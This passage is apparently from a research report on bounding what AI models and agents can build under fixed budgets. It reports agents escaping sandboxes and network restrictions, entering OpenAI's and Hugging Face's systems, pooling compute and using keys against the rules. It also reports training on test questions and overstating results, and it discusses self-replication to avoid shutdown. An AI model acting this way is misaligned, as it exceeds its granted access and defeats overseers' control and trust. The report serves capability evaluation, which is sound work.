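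GPT-6.2 and the specialised models each did part of the job in this experiment, so the result shows what they can do together. If the specialised models are in S, and b covers the computing and the laboratory work, the result is evidence that the task belongs to C(GPT-6.2, b, S, p) for a suitable p. It is much weaker evidence of what GPT-6.2 could do without them. OpenAI's word "intrinsic" describes the design of the shapes better than it describes the finished proteins, although the company tested sequence design in a separate experiment.

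The comparison of 11% with 19% gives no sign that GPT-6.2 raises the specialised models' success rate, though the two figures come from different experiments. GPT-6.2 might instead save labor by making decisions that experts normally make in such a project, such as which programs to use and how strictly to filter the candidates. If it can make those decisions well, it may help a group with no experts much more than a laboratory full of them. D could then be almost empty for a budget with 500 hours of expert time and large for a budget with none.

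An evaluator could find out by running the project with the specialised models alone, with the general model alone, and with both, allowing the same number of expert hours each time. If only the combination succeeds, there is no good way to measure how much each contributed, but judging an inability claim doesn't require that. People can use both, so a claim that they can't do the task with GPT-6.2 would be false.

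凤凰网 reports that in a test scored by computer, GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion, a specialised program, at designing proteins around a given feature, but a newer internal OpenAI model did clearly better. People with access to that model might no longer need RFdiffusion for this step.

### Why the list needs a date

Suppose testers find on 31 May that a model cannot classify the rows of a thirty-column table within a $5 budget, because it writes poor training scripts. On 1 June somebody publishes a program that trains a good classifier from any table with a single command. The model can run that command, so it can now do the task with the same parameters and budget. The testers' claim is true only for the models, data and tools that were public on 31 May.

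Changes like this are frequent. Tamarind Bio, which runs such programs for customers, describes three teams that released new protein-structure models within a few weeks of one another. All three reported better results than AlphaFold3, and Tamarind Bio's tests confirmed them. A claim that assumed AlphaFold3 was the best available program would have become outdated in those weeks.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts open-weight language models consistently 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. So if a claim relies on only closed models having some ability, the developer should expect it to hold for about a year at most. A new release can also make a task cheaper much more suddenly than falling prices do. The cost of a well-trained small model can drop from thousands of dollars to the cost of a download on the day somebody publishes one.

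Open-weight models stay in the stock because, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts it, they come with "no undo button". But a company may withdraw a service, such as a closed model, or add a filter to it, and some tasks may then drop out of C(M, b, S, p). A developer should therefore list services separately from things people can keep, and should not assume that a service will be withdrawn.

Nobody can list everything that is public, but for each proxy task a developer can list the best public models, datasets and programs the testers found, with version numbers and the date of the search. The list should also show which of these the tested model could use. If the model was tested without numpy, for instance, it had fewer public tools than users have.

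The list also makes it easier to decide when to test again. If a new open-weight model beats the listed ones on a proxy task, testers can add it and repeat that part of the test without starting over. They should also repeat the baseline test, because the new model helps people who don't have M. A developer who can't keep checking should give the claim an end date. A date a few months ahead would be reasonable in a field where open models catch up within a year, though an important release might require an earlier test.

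Tools that the tested model builds also become part of the public stock once somebody publishes them. A comparison made on the day of Claude's release would miss a classifier that Claude later trains and that a clerk posts online. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* makes a similar point about open models: a comparison at release does not settle what harm they do later. Closed models are only partly different, because Anthropic could stop offering Claude but people would still have copies of the classifier.

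## Separating the user's resources from those the AI system controls

An AI agent on a company's server and a clerk can both use a published classifier for free, but their other resources differ. The clerk has a bank account, some spare time and a name to put on a contract, while the agent has the tokens, machines and passwords that somebody has given it. A developer who writes that a model cannot do X could mean that no user can do X with the model's help, or that the AI system cannot do X on its own, without anyone asking for it or helping. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* covers both cases by asking what a model could enable a particular actor, or the model itself, to accomplish.

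The two claims concern the same model but need different budgets. Suppose the task is again to predict the missing labels of 2,000 customer records, and that a good classifier needs 200 new examples labelled by someone who knows the customers. A clerk with $100 and five free hours can label those examples in under two hours and let Claude do the rest. Claude running alone, with 50,000 tokens and an hour on a laptop but no human labor, cannot get the examples and probably fails. At another company, Claude running alone might do better than the clerk, because it has the password to a database that already contains the examples.

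If the user has every resource the system has, the user can let the system work and so accomplish anything it could do alone. A developer who shows that such users cannot do a task has therefore also shown that the system cannot do it alone. This reasoning fails if the system has even one resource the users lack, such as a database password.

Saying that a system acts on its own account implies nothing about its motives. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it tends to do (its propensities), and an inability claim concerns only what it can do.

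CSIS compares a user's resources to a partly built ladder. A state, a laboratory or an expert starts with some of the rungs, such as money, staff, materials or a distribution network, and AI can add some of the missing ones. For instance, a model can write a persuasive text but does not supply an audience, so it may enable an organisation with many readers to reach its goal while leaving a beginner far short of it.

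### How security researchers describe people

Security researchers already describe attackers by headcount, skill, time, money, infrastructure and access. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, combines these into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same levels to study how to protect research ideas.

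| Level | People and skill | Time | Money | Infrastructure and access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access to the target |
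| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people experienced in various relevant professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades |

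OC3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who have much less money and expertise but already have access to the organisation's systems. By definition, each level includes the capacities of the levels below it.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which AI companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, describes an attacker very similar to OC3. Its "non-state external threats" are roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. The Code treats insiders separately, and its definition of insider threats includes AI models, such as a model that copies its own parameters out of the company.

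### Using these figures for people who build things

These definitions describe people who steal models or attack computer systems. RAND limited its study to the theft, copying or mimicry of a model's parameters. In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the definition helps a company decide whom its security has to keep out. A company can skip that part of the Code for any model less capable than some open-weight model, presumably because a thief would gain little, though people might still build a great deal with such a model. An evaluator who applies the figures to people building with a model therefore has to argue that the figures fit.

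Borrowing RAND's levels has advantages. They put numbers on several resources at once, companies and regulators already know them, and a claim that holds for one level also holds for the levels below it. RAND also invites readers to choose the level that fits best and adapt it where their concerns differ.

Most of the entries need changing, though. Suppose a group the size of OC3 has to build a small model that translates business letters into Greek. Ten security professionals may know no Greek, so a more suitable group might contain seven translators and three programmers. It matters whether they have an account with Claude, permission to fine-tune a model, and a collection of Greek letters. Attack infrastructure will not help them train the model, and there is no target to access.

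The definitions also don't list compute and data separately. If the group spent its $1 million renting H100s at the mid-October price, it would get about 365,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 125 H100s continuously for four months. It is also unclear whether the budget includes wages. At $100 an hour, a year of full-time work by the 100 people in OC4 would cost about $20 million, twice that level's budget. An evaluator has to decide whether the budget excludes their labor or they work for less, and state which.

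Insiders need a separate budget from criminal groups. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that OC3 combines the two because defending against either takes a comparable investment, but that doesn't mean they could build the same things. An employee with a few thousand dollars and the company's private training data might build a better translator than ten outsiders with $1 million.

RAND warns that its estimates are for a single operation, so the chance that at least one group succeeds is higher when many try. Likewise, if each of 100 independent groups has a 2% chance of building the translator, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. RAND also points out that well-resourced groups reuse what they have already developed, so their next operation costs much less. Similarly, a group that trained a Greek translator last year starts with a working model, and its budget should list that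 model as well as its cash.

An evaluator who borrows a level can reasonably keep its headcount, time and money as a starting point. They then rewrite the skills, infrastructure and access for the task, add compute and data, and give a reason for each change.

### Granted resources

An AI system has no savings or free evenings. It starts with what people grant it:

- **Tokens**, which limit how much the model can read and write.
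- **Machines**, such as a laptop, a rented chip or a share of a cluster.
- **Credentials**, meaning the passwords and keys that open accounts, databases and services.
- **Spending authority**, such as a prepaid card or permission to place orders.

Many of the agents that Rank and colleagues tested in PostTrainBench stopped well before their ten hours on an H100 were up. The grant still counts as the full ten hours, because a better agent could have used them.

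Sharkey and colleagues call such resources affordances. A system's *contextual capabilities* are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. Its *reachable capabilities* also include what it could do with affordances it could eventually obtain. Their example is a model like GPT-4, which may be unable to add two six-digit numbers but can find a calculator if it can browse the web. "Eventually" sets no limit on time or resources, so reachable capability needs a budget for the same reasons as constructive capability.

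Some permissions let an AI system obtain more resources. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a system that can create cloud accounts and manage their credentials can allocate resources to itself. A better estimate of its budget would include the most computing that those accounts could rent before a spending limit or a person stopped them. Counting the permission as one more password would badly understate the budget.

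The resources granted to an AI system can also change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that operators may expand a system's role after deployment, so the initial restrictions are incomplete evidence of later limits. A list of granted resources therefore needs a date and someone to enforce it. Sharkey and colleagues would also have auditors review any proposal to change a system's affordances.

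### Gained resources

A system can also gain resources that nobody meant to give it, by earning, finding or taking them. Earning has the least evidence so far. In the test environments of *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents had limited resources and needed energy to keep running. They produced things of value, traded and supported one another without explicit economic instructions. This suggests that agents will trade when it helps them keep running, but not that they could earn enough from real customers to do so. A system might also ask its users for resources, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* warns that future systems may manipulate badly informed users into giving them more.

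In PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max was given an API key but used it against the rules to generate training data, so the key was partly a resource the agent was granted and partly one it gained. Rank and colleagues found that the written rule made such use much less common but did not end it. The agent had considered generating 200 to 500 examples of creative writing. At $0.50 per million tokens and 1,000 tokens per example, 500 examples would cost about 25 cents. Because the rule did not disable the key, the practical limit was how much could be charged to the account. When assessing what a system can do, an evaluator should count everything a credential gives access to, including uses that the instructions forbid.

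Larger gains followed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models on difficult cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions. They entered parts of OpenAI's own research network and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also shared discoveries, divided the work and pooled the computing power of separate runs, which OpenAI says took their capabilities well beyond what one agent might achieve alone. A compute limit on each run therefore no longer limited their combined effort.

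The extra access did little to improve test scores, because most agents already had the answer they needed before they went on to target Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had intentionally reduced the models' safeguards for the evaluation. The incident is therefore good evidence of what such models can gain with reduced safeguards, but weaker evidence about the versions that customers use.

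Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models under test entered real outside systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Each run involved a single copy of a model and lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In one run, Claude Mythos 5, which had been given no money, needed an account and looked for a way to pay for something the registration required. It failed, but then found a free service that served the same purpose.

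The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in its own test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Internet access was therefore a granted resource, although the model went on to take unauthorised actions.

These incidents are rare. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, and found no other case as severe. But most of those runs probably offered no opportunity for such an incident. When Anthropic built a simulated task that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. If a deployment is likely to offer such an opportunity, an evaluator should use rates like these instead of the average over all runs.

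### When the budget depends on the model

A user's budget doesn't depend on the model, since a clerk with $100 has the same $100 whichever model the clerk uses. An evaluator can therefore specify that budget before choosing a model. But when an AI system can gain resources itself, a more capable model ends up with a larger budget, so two models that start with the same grant may soon have very different amounts to spend. The argument can also become circular, because a developer who claims that a model cannot do a task within a budget must first argue that the model cannot enlarge the budget, which is another inability claim.

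One way out is to start from the granted resources and work forward in steps. Let bₜ be the amount of a resource that the system controls at the start of week t, cₜ the amount it uses up that week, and gₜ the amount it gains. Then

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − cₜ + gₜ,

with a separate calculation for each resource. The gain gₜ depends on the model and on what it already has.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes when an agent can pay its own way. Its expected revenue has to be at least as large as its operating cost, which includes model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Suppose an agent has $100 to build a table classifier, and sells labels from whatever version it has finished so far. Every week it spends all its money on improving and running the classifier, and each dollar spent brings in r dollars by the following week. Since cₜ = bₜ and gₜ = r·bₜ, the rule becomes bₜ₊₁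 = r·bₜ. Over n weeks, the agent spends a total of

100 × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) dollars.

| Return on each dollar (r) | Total spent in 10 weeks | Total spent in 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $200 | $200 |
| $0.90 | $651 | $996 |
| $1.10 | $1,594 | About $141,000 |
| $1.20 | $2,596 | About $6.6 million |

When r is below 1, each gain is smaller than the last, and the total stays below 100/(1 − r) dollars however long the agent continues. With a return of 50 cents, an evaluator can therefore cover the earnings with a money budget of $200. When r is above 1, the gains compound, and only a deadline or another cap limits the total. A modest improvement in the model, or cheaper tokens, could move r from 0.9 to 1.1, which would raise the year's total from just under $1,000 to about $141,000.

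Compounding rarely lasts, because demand is limited. If people never buy more than $300 worth of labels a week, an agent that gets back $1.20 for each dollar it spends will spend about $14,800 in a year, instead of the $6.6 million it would spend without that limit. A developer who relies on such a cap needs evidence for it, such as the size of the market or a payment limit that a bank enforces.

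Found and taken resources usually arrive all at once rather than at a steady rate. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of finding a key worth $10,000 of computing. The expected gain is $100, but adding $100 to the budget would be a mistake because the agent gets either $10,000 or nothing. A task that needs the $10,000 is outside C(M, b, S, p) when p is 0.9, but may be inside when p is 0.01 if the agent succeeds whenever it has the key. The small probability matters if the company runs thousands of copies, because one of them will probably find the key.

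Having its own money also doesn't make an agent independent of its operator. *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that an agent that covers its own costs may still depend on a particular machine or account, so shutting that down can disable the agent however much money it has. An agent that could maintain copies of itself elsewhere would be harder to stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this ability among those relevant to loss of control, though experts disagree about which combination of abilities would be enough.

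Reporting two budgets helps when a claim is about a system acting alone. The first includes only the resources the system has been granted and assumes that every limit holds. The second adds the most resources the evaluator thinks the system could plausibly gain before somebody notices and intervenes. If the claim holds only for the smaller budget, it depends on the limits being enforced, and the developer has to show that the enforcement works.

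### Mixed cases

Suppose a clerk has $100, puts $50 on a prepaid card and lets Claude spend it. A claim about what the clerk could build should use a budget of $100, because the clerk can spend the other $50 on the same project, while a claim about Claude alone should use $50. If Claude can ask for more, the other $50 counts as a resource it might gain. Any time the clerk spends answering Claude's questions counts as labor, and a claim about Claude alone has to exclude results that depended on that labor.

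Suppose a company runs its internal agents on 1,000 H100s. If the company wants to build something, it is the user and its budget includes all the chips. If an agent diverts chips for an unapproved purpose, its budget is the share it can divert multiplied by the time until somebody notices. One percent of the cluster is 240 H100 hours a day, worth about $658 at the mid-October price. In the OpenAI incident, the agents regained internet access on 8 July, and the alert that led to their discovery came on 19 July. If an agent diverted 1% of the company's cluster for the same eleven days, the compute would be worth about $7,200, more than seven times the money budget of OC1. Such an agent resembles RAND's insiders, who have little money of their own but extensive access.

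A thousand hobbyists with $20 each have a pooled budget of $20,000 only if they work on one project. If they all train the same classifier separately, each has a budget of $20, and the number of attempts raises only the chance that somebody succeeds. If they divide the work and share data and code, their money, compute and labor add up, minus whatever they spend on coordination, but their elapsed time does not.

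If an evaluator gives each of 50 agents ten hours on a chip and lets them exchange files, the evaluation measures what the group can do with 500 chip-hours. Reporting the result as the work of one agent with ten hours would overstate what a single agent can do and understate the danger of letting many agents communicate.

### Counting each resource once

Resources that move between a user and an AI system are easy to count twice. To avoid this, an evaluator can first decide who and what belongs to the effort, then count once whatever these members hold at the start and whatever later comes in from outside. Transfers between members don't count. Suppose the clerk, who has $100 and five free hours, gives Claude the $50 card. Claude uses $20 of it to rent a chip, downloads a public dataset and earns $15 by selling labels to another company. Handing over the card adds nothing to the total, but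 the dataset and the $15 each count once.

| Item | Clerk and Claude together | Claude alone |
|---|---|---|
| Money at the start | $100 | $50 |
| The $50 card | Already in the $100 | Already in the $50 |
| Chip rental for $20 | Paid from the money above | Paid from the money above |
| Label sales to another company | $15 | $15 |
| The clerk's free time | 5 hours | None |
| Public dataset | In the public stock | In the public stock |
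| **Total** | **$115 and 5 hours** | **$65** |

The pair never had more than $115 between them, but adding the card to the clerk's $100 would give $150 before any sales, and adding the two totals would give $180. If the clerk had bought the labels, the $15 would have moved within the pair and their total would have stayed at $100. The same payment would have counted as a gain for Claude alone, because the clerk is not part of that claim.

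The resources a credential gives access to should also be counted only once. If a key opens an account with $500 of computing, the budget should include either the $500 or the chip-hours it buys, but not both. If two agents have the same key, they share the $500.

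## What AI agents have built under fixed budgets

Every task an agent completes within a budget gives a lower bound on what people can get built with that budget. Most of the evidence comes from 2026, when several research groups gave agents a fixed number of hours on one chip and asked them to train small language models. Some useful things can also be built without training a model.

### A program in place of the model

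In *AutoHarness*, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote programs to play one-player games. These programs earned an average reward above 0.85, which the model did not reach when it chose the moves itself. Earning that reward on these games is therefore within the model's constructive capability if the budget covers the rounds of testing and revision and includes access to them.

Rank and colleagues mention two other projects that apply the same loop of writing, testing and revising to harder problems. In AlgoTune, language models sped up numerical programs moderately but found no new algorithms. AlphaEvolve, which keeps the best versions of a program and has language models revise them again, did discover new algorithms.

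### Training small models in ten hours

PostTrainBench sets a harder kind of task, in which an agent has ten hours on one H100 to produce a version of a base model that does as well as possible on one test. Rank and colleagues paired each of four open-weight base models (Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B and Google's Gemma-3-4B) with seven tests, making 28 combinations. The agent has open access to the internet, but it starts without code, training data or recommended settings, and nobody helps it. It may not train on the test questions or change the scoring program.

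The overall score is a weighted average. If the makers' own tuned models average s_official on a test and the untrained base models average s_base, the test's weight is proportional to

1 / (s_official − s_base).

With these weights, matching the makers on any one test adds the same amount to an agent's overall score, about 6.2 points.

In the first published results, Claude Opus 4.6, working through Claude Code, scored highest of the agents, at 23.2%. The makers' own trained versions of the models scored 51.1%, and the base models without further training scored 7.5%. Giving the base models a few worked examples in the prompt raised their score to 18.1%, and only five of the 22 agent setups beat that. Claude's whole lead over the prompted base models came from function calling, in which a model has to write a correctly formed request to another program. On the other six tests combined, ten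 hours of training did about as well as putting examples in the prompt.

Newer agents score much higher. In the conference version of the paper by Rank and colleagues, the best agent scores 27.9%. *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists later scores from PostTrainBench's public results, where OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 36.2%, using the company's programming tool Codex.

| Test (scores in %) | Untrained base models | Base models with a few examples | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Makers' models |
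|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 85.0 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 36.2 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 70.2 |
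| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 29.2 |
| **Weighted average** | **7.5** | **18.1** | **23.2** | **36.2** | **51.1** |

Claude Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the gap between the untrained models and the makers' models, and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 66%. In Claude Code, successive versions of Claude Opus, from 4.5 to 4.8, scored 17.1%, 23.2%, 28.6% and 32.9% with the same hours and the same type of chip. GPT-5.4 scored slightly below GPT-5.2, though the difference was within the variation between runs. The list includes no GPT-6 model, so the best score that users could get in December 2026 is probably higher. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports fast progress in the abilities that matter for AI research, and that these are becoming harder to measure.

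### Why agents can beat the makers on a narrow target

GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, while Google's own tuned version scored 67%. An agent also trained SmolLM3-3B to score 91%, compared with 84% for the version that Hugging Face had deliberately trained to use tools.

There is some reason to doubt the 89%, because a public copy of this test labels the test questions as training data, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on them for three of the four base models. The run behind the 89% presumably passed the AI judge's check for cheating, but the judge can miss cases. The general conclusion is safer than this figure, because GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94.4% over all four models, compared with 85.0% for the makers' versions.

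Such a result takes few resources partly because an untrained base model often fails for superficial reasons. Qwen3-1.7B scored 8.5% on the graduate-level science questions, although guessing would give 25%, because it often did not answer in the required form. A few thousand suitable examples can correct that, and many scripts for this kind of training are available online. The agent can also score its model in minutes and try again. Google's model, by contrast, has to hold a conversation, write code, handle many languages and refuse some requests, and an agent that trains for function calling alone can let all of these abilities get worse.

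A narrow target can still be hard. Competition mathematics is as narrow as function calling, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 7.5% on it, against 29.2% for the makers' models. The base models lack much of the reasoning that these problems need, so correcting the format of their answers gains little. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach an overall score of around 30% fairly easily by fixing formats. They thought agents would probably have to train on the outputs of stronger models, use reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers), or find new methods to get near 50%.

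The averages also favour the agents, because each agent handed in 28 specialised models, while the makers' average comes from four general ones. No agent had to build a single model that does well on all seven tests. An agent that split its ten hours equally among the tests would have less than an hour and a half for each, and agents achieved little in the one-hour runs. For many inability claims, however, the narrow result is the relevant one, because the user may need the model for only one task, such as filling in requests to a booking system.

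Single runs are unreliable. GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5% on function calling with a standard deviation of 40.8 points, so some runs must have gone very well and others very badly. An evaluator who requires a 90% success rate from one run would exclude this task. But a user who can score the finished models can pay for several runs and keep the best one.

### What a better workflow adds

An agent's workflow, meaning the instructions, tools and order of steps that people give it, can greatly affect its score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own Codex but 7.7% in OpenCode, a free alternative, which is barely above the score with no training. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17% in both Claude Code and OpenCode. An evaluator who tested only in OpenCode would have badly underestimated the OpenAI model but not Claude.

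*FT-Dojo* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the workflows of two agents on thirteen tasks from mathematics, patents, chemistry, finance and questions about tables. The agents had 12 hours on one B200 chip and could use at most 2,000 training examples per task. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. OpenHands, a general-purpose programming agent, got the same training tools as FT-Agent, which had a workflow designed for this kind of training. FT-Agent plans each round from short summaries of the earlier ones, tries the plan on a small sample before the full training, and then studies the trained model's mistakes.

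FT-Agent did best on ten of the thirteen tasks. It completed an average of 8.8 rounds per task, against 3.7 for OpenHands, and a larger share of its rounds improved the model. On one task, OpenHands spent all its time on a single round of 410 steps. The extra rounds cost little, since fees for the repeated attempts averaged $5.73 per task for FT-Agent and $3.92 for OpenHands.

Some of the differences on single tasks depend on very few questions. In competition mathematics, FT-Agent scored 13.3% and everything else scored zero, but 13.3% is two correct answers out of fifteen. On drawing charts from tables, FT-Agent got nine out of 25, OpenHands got six, and the starting model got one. The pattern over thirteen tasks is more convincing. FT-Agent also beat experienced human practitioners on most tasks, but the practitioners cleaned the data with simple rules, while FT-Agent could use GPT-5 to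 clean it and write new examples. The comparison therefore shows little about how well experts could do with the same help.

In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents written procedures, based on how experienced people train models, for preparing data, training, evaluating, planning and keeping records. They used PostTrainBench with its ten-hour limit, but ran it on an H20, a weaker Nvidia chip.

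| Agent | Ordinary command line | With AutoTrainess |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 23.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.7% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 12.1% | 19.6% |

The weakest agent gained the most from AutoTrainess's procedures. The 3.7-point gain for GPT-5.4 in Codex is less certain, because different groups have measured the same agent without AutoTrainess at 19.0%, 20.2% and 23.2%. That 4.2-point spread is larger than the gain.

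The procedures also depend on one another. With all four, GPT-5.4 scored 32.6% on Qwen3-4B, compared with 26.7% on the ordinary command line. When Yu and colleagues removed only the training procedure, the score dropped to 20.2%, lower than with the command line alone. Removing the evaluation procedure raised the share of failed evaluation steps from 7.6% to 22.8%.

General agents also tend to pick a familiar method and spend the rest of the run adjusting its details. *TrainExplorer* describes a system that addresses this weakness. One agent selects possible strategies from a library of more than 300 research papers. Other agents then propose changes, carry them out and assess them, altering one part of the process at a time to tell which change helped. Claude Code running the model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 31.7% on PostTrainBench. With TrainExplorer the same model scored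 39.0%, more than GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. In a trial on Qwen3-1.7B, removing the library and planning step lowered the score by 5.3 points, and allowing several changes at once lowered it by 3.6.

Part of the 39.0% may be luck. TrainExplorer keeps whichever model scored highest during the search, and if the search uses the test questions, that model will tend to look slightly better than it is. TrainExplorer's developers evaluated it three more times, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

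GLM-4.7, an older model from the same company, scored 7.5% in OpenCode, the same as the untrained base models. *TrainExplorer* lists a score of 33.4% for GLM-4.7 with ANDES, a tool that helps an agent generate training data. The two scores come from different experiments, so the tool may not explain the entire difference. Still, the second score shows that GLM-4.7 can post-train a model, while the first alone would have suggested that it can't.

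The code for AutoTrainess is public, so users can download it and benefit from years of other people's experience. In these studies, a workflow added roughly 4 to 7 points without a new model, about as much as upgrading from one version of Claude Opus to the next.

### More time, tokens and data

Extra resources helped only when the agent used them well. Rank and colleagues tried 20-hour runs but dropped them because agents often stopped within ten hours. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% at its medium reasoning setting and 17.2% at the high one, which used almost twice as many tokens. Rank and colleagues suspect the score fell because the longer run forced the agent to compress its record of earlier work more often. For GPT-5.3 Codex, by contrast, the high setting used 2.8 times the tokens and raised the score from 13.8% to 17.8%.

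More data can also worsen results when time is fixed. Li and colleagues raised the limit from 2,000 to 5,000 examples on five tasks. Results improved on some, including one of the patent tasks, but got worse on drawing charts, because processing the larger set left less time for new attempts. Replacing the planning model GPT-5.2 with the older GPT-4o lowered scores on that patent task and on drawing charts by about 15 points, even though the models that cleaned the data stayed the same.

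How much an agent gains from extra time depends on its workflow. On competition mathematics, *TrainExplorer* reports that Claude Code made no further progress after five hours, while TrainExplorer's best score during the search rose from 13.3% to 33.3% between the fifth hour and the tenth. An evaluator who used only Claude Code would conclude that a time budget above five hours makes no difference.

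### Adapting known methods and inventing new ones

Nearly everything the agents did in PostTrainBench was already described in textbooks or on the web. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Only the Claude agents also tried reinforcement learning, using a published method. GPT-5.6 Sol's work on Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, looks similar. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol needed only a brief prompt to choose the settings, select the chips and run the post-training script. Automating this work is useful, but it falls far short of devising a new kind of training.

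*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which models had to invent a training method that improved on existing ones as much as a recent human discovery had. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The tested models had never seen the paper that introduced it. The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 40 to 60, for example, Sol's best attempt would have reached 43.

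The agents' write-ups also overstated what they had found, so an evaluator should measure what an agent built and ignore its own account. Two newer models that already knew of the human method did better but still did not fully match it. They may have improved because using a known method is easier than inventing one, or simply because they are better researchers.

Agents got a similar result on less clearly defined research questions. In the two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors rejected both answers. Two papers and one training method are a small sample, and each result is only a lower bound on capability.

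The boundary between adapting and inventing is not sharp. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a system that wrote a GPU program for part of AlphaFold and beat the best human versions by more than 15%. Engineers who had set the problem found its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". The system also trained its model while working on the problem, so the result didn't come from software alone. The article also describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which four recent improvements are credited partly to AI systems. Muon, one of the contest's deeper improvements, came from original research by humans and cut the training time by 21%.

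An agent may fail to discover a method even with a budget of thousands of dollars, but once the method is public, current agents can often find and apply it in an afternoon.

### What the studies varied

| Study | Varied | Left fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Rank and colleagues | Agent, harness, reasoning setting, time | One H100, four base models, open internet, no human help |
| Li and colleagues | Workflow, planning model, number of examples, size of the trained model | 12 hours on one B200, supervised fine-tuning |
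| Yu and colleagues | Agent, harness, each part of the workflow | 10 hours on one H20 |
| *TrainExplorer* | Workflow and its two main parts | 10 hours on one chip |
| Owen and Bye | Model | The human method to match |

None of the four post-training studies gave an agent more than one chip or an hour of an expert's advice during a run. The agents trained only models with at most about 7 billion parameters. A PostTrainBench run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $50 in tokens and chip time. A single amateur with $1,000, the upper limit of RAND's lowest level, could pay for twenty such runs and keep the best model, or rent several chips and try to train a larger one.

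## Setting an upper limit on what a model could build

The lower bound would rise if an amateur with $1,000 beat the agents in these studies. An inability claim needs an *upper bound*, a level that nobody in the threat model will exceed with their budget. No test can measure an upper bound, because a test shows only what somebody achieved with the methods they tried. A developer has to argue for one from assumptions that may turn out to be wrong.

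Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model how far test results can fall short of the truth. They rank tests by the level of capability each can detect, and take the highest level a system passes as the estimate. They assume that a system never passes a test above its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with sensitivity r, the chance that the estimate is at least d levels too low is

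e^(−r·d).

The estimate is two or more levels too low 37% of the time when r = 0.5 and 14% of the time when r = 1. Better tests reduce the shortfall but never eliminate it, and testers seldom have a good estimate of r.

### What a series of failures shows

Suppose an agent tries 30 times to train a small model that reaches some target score, at $30 a run, and never succeeds. If each run succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − q)^n. The usual upper limit is the value of q at which this chance drops to 5%, which is

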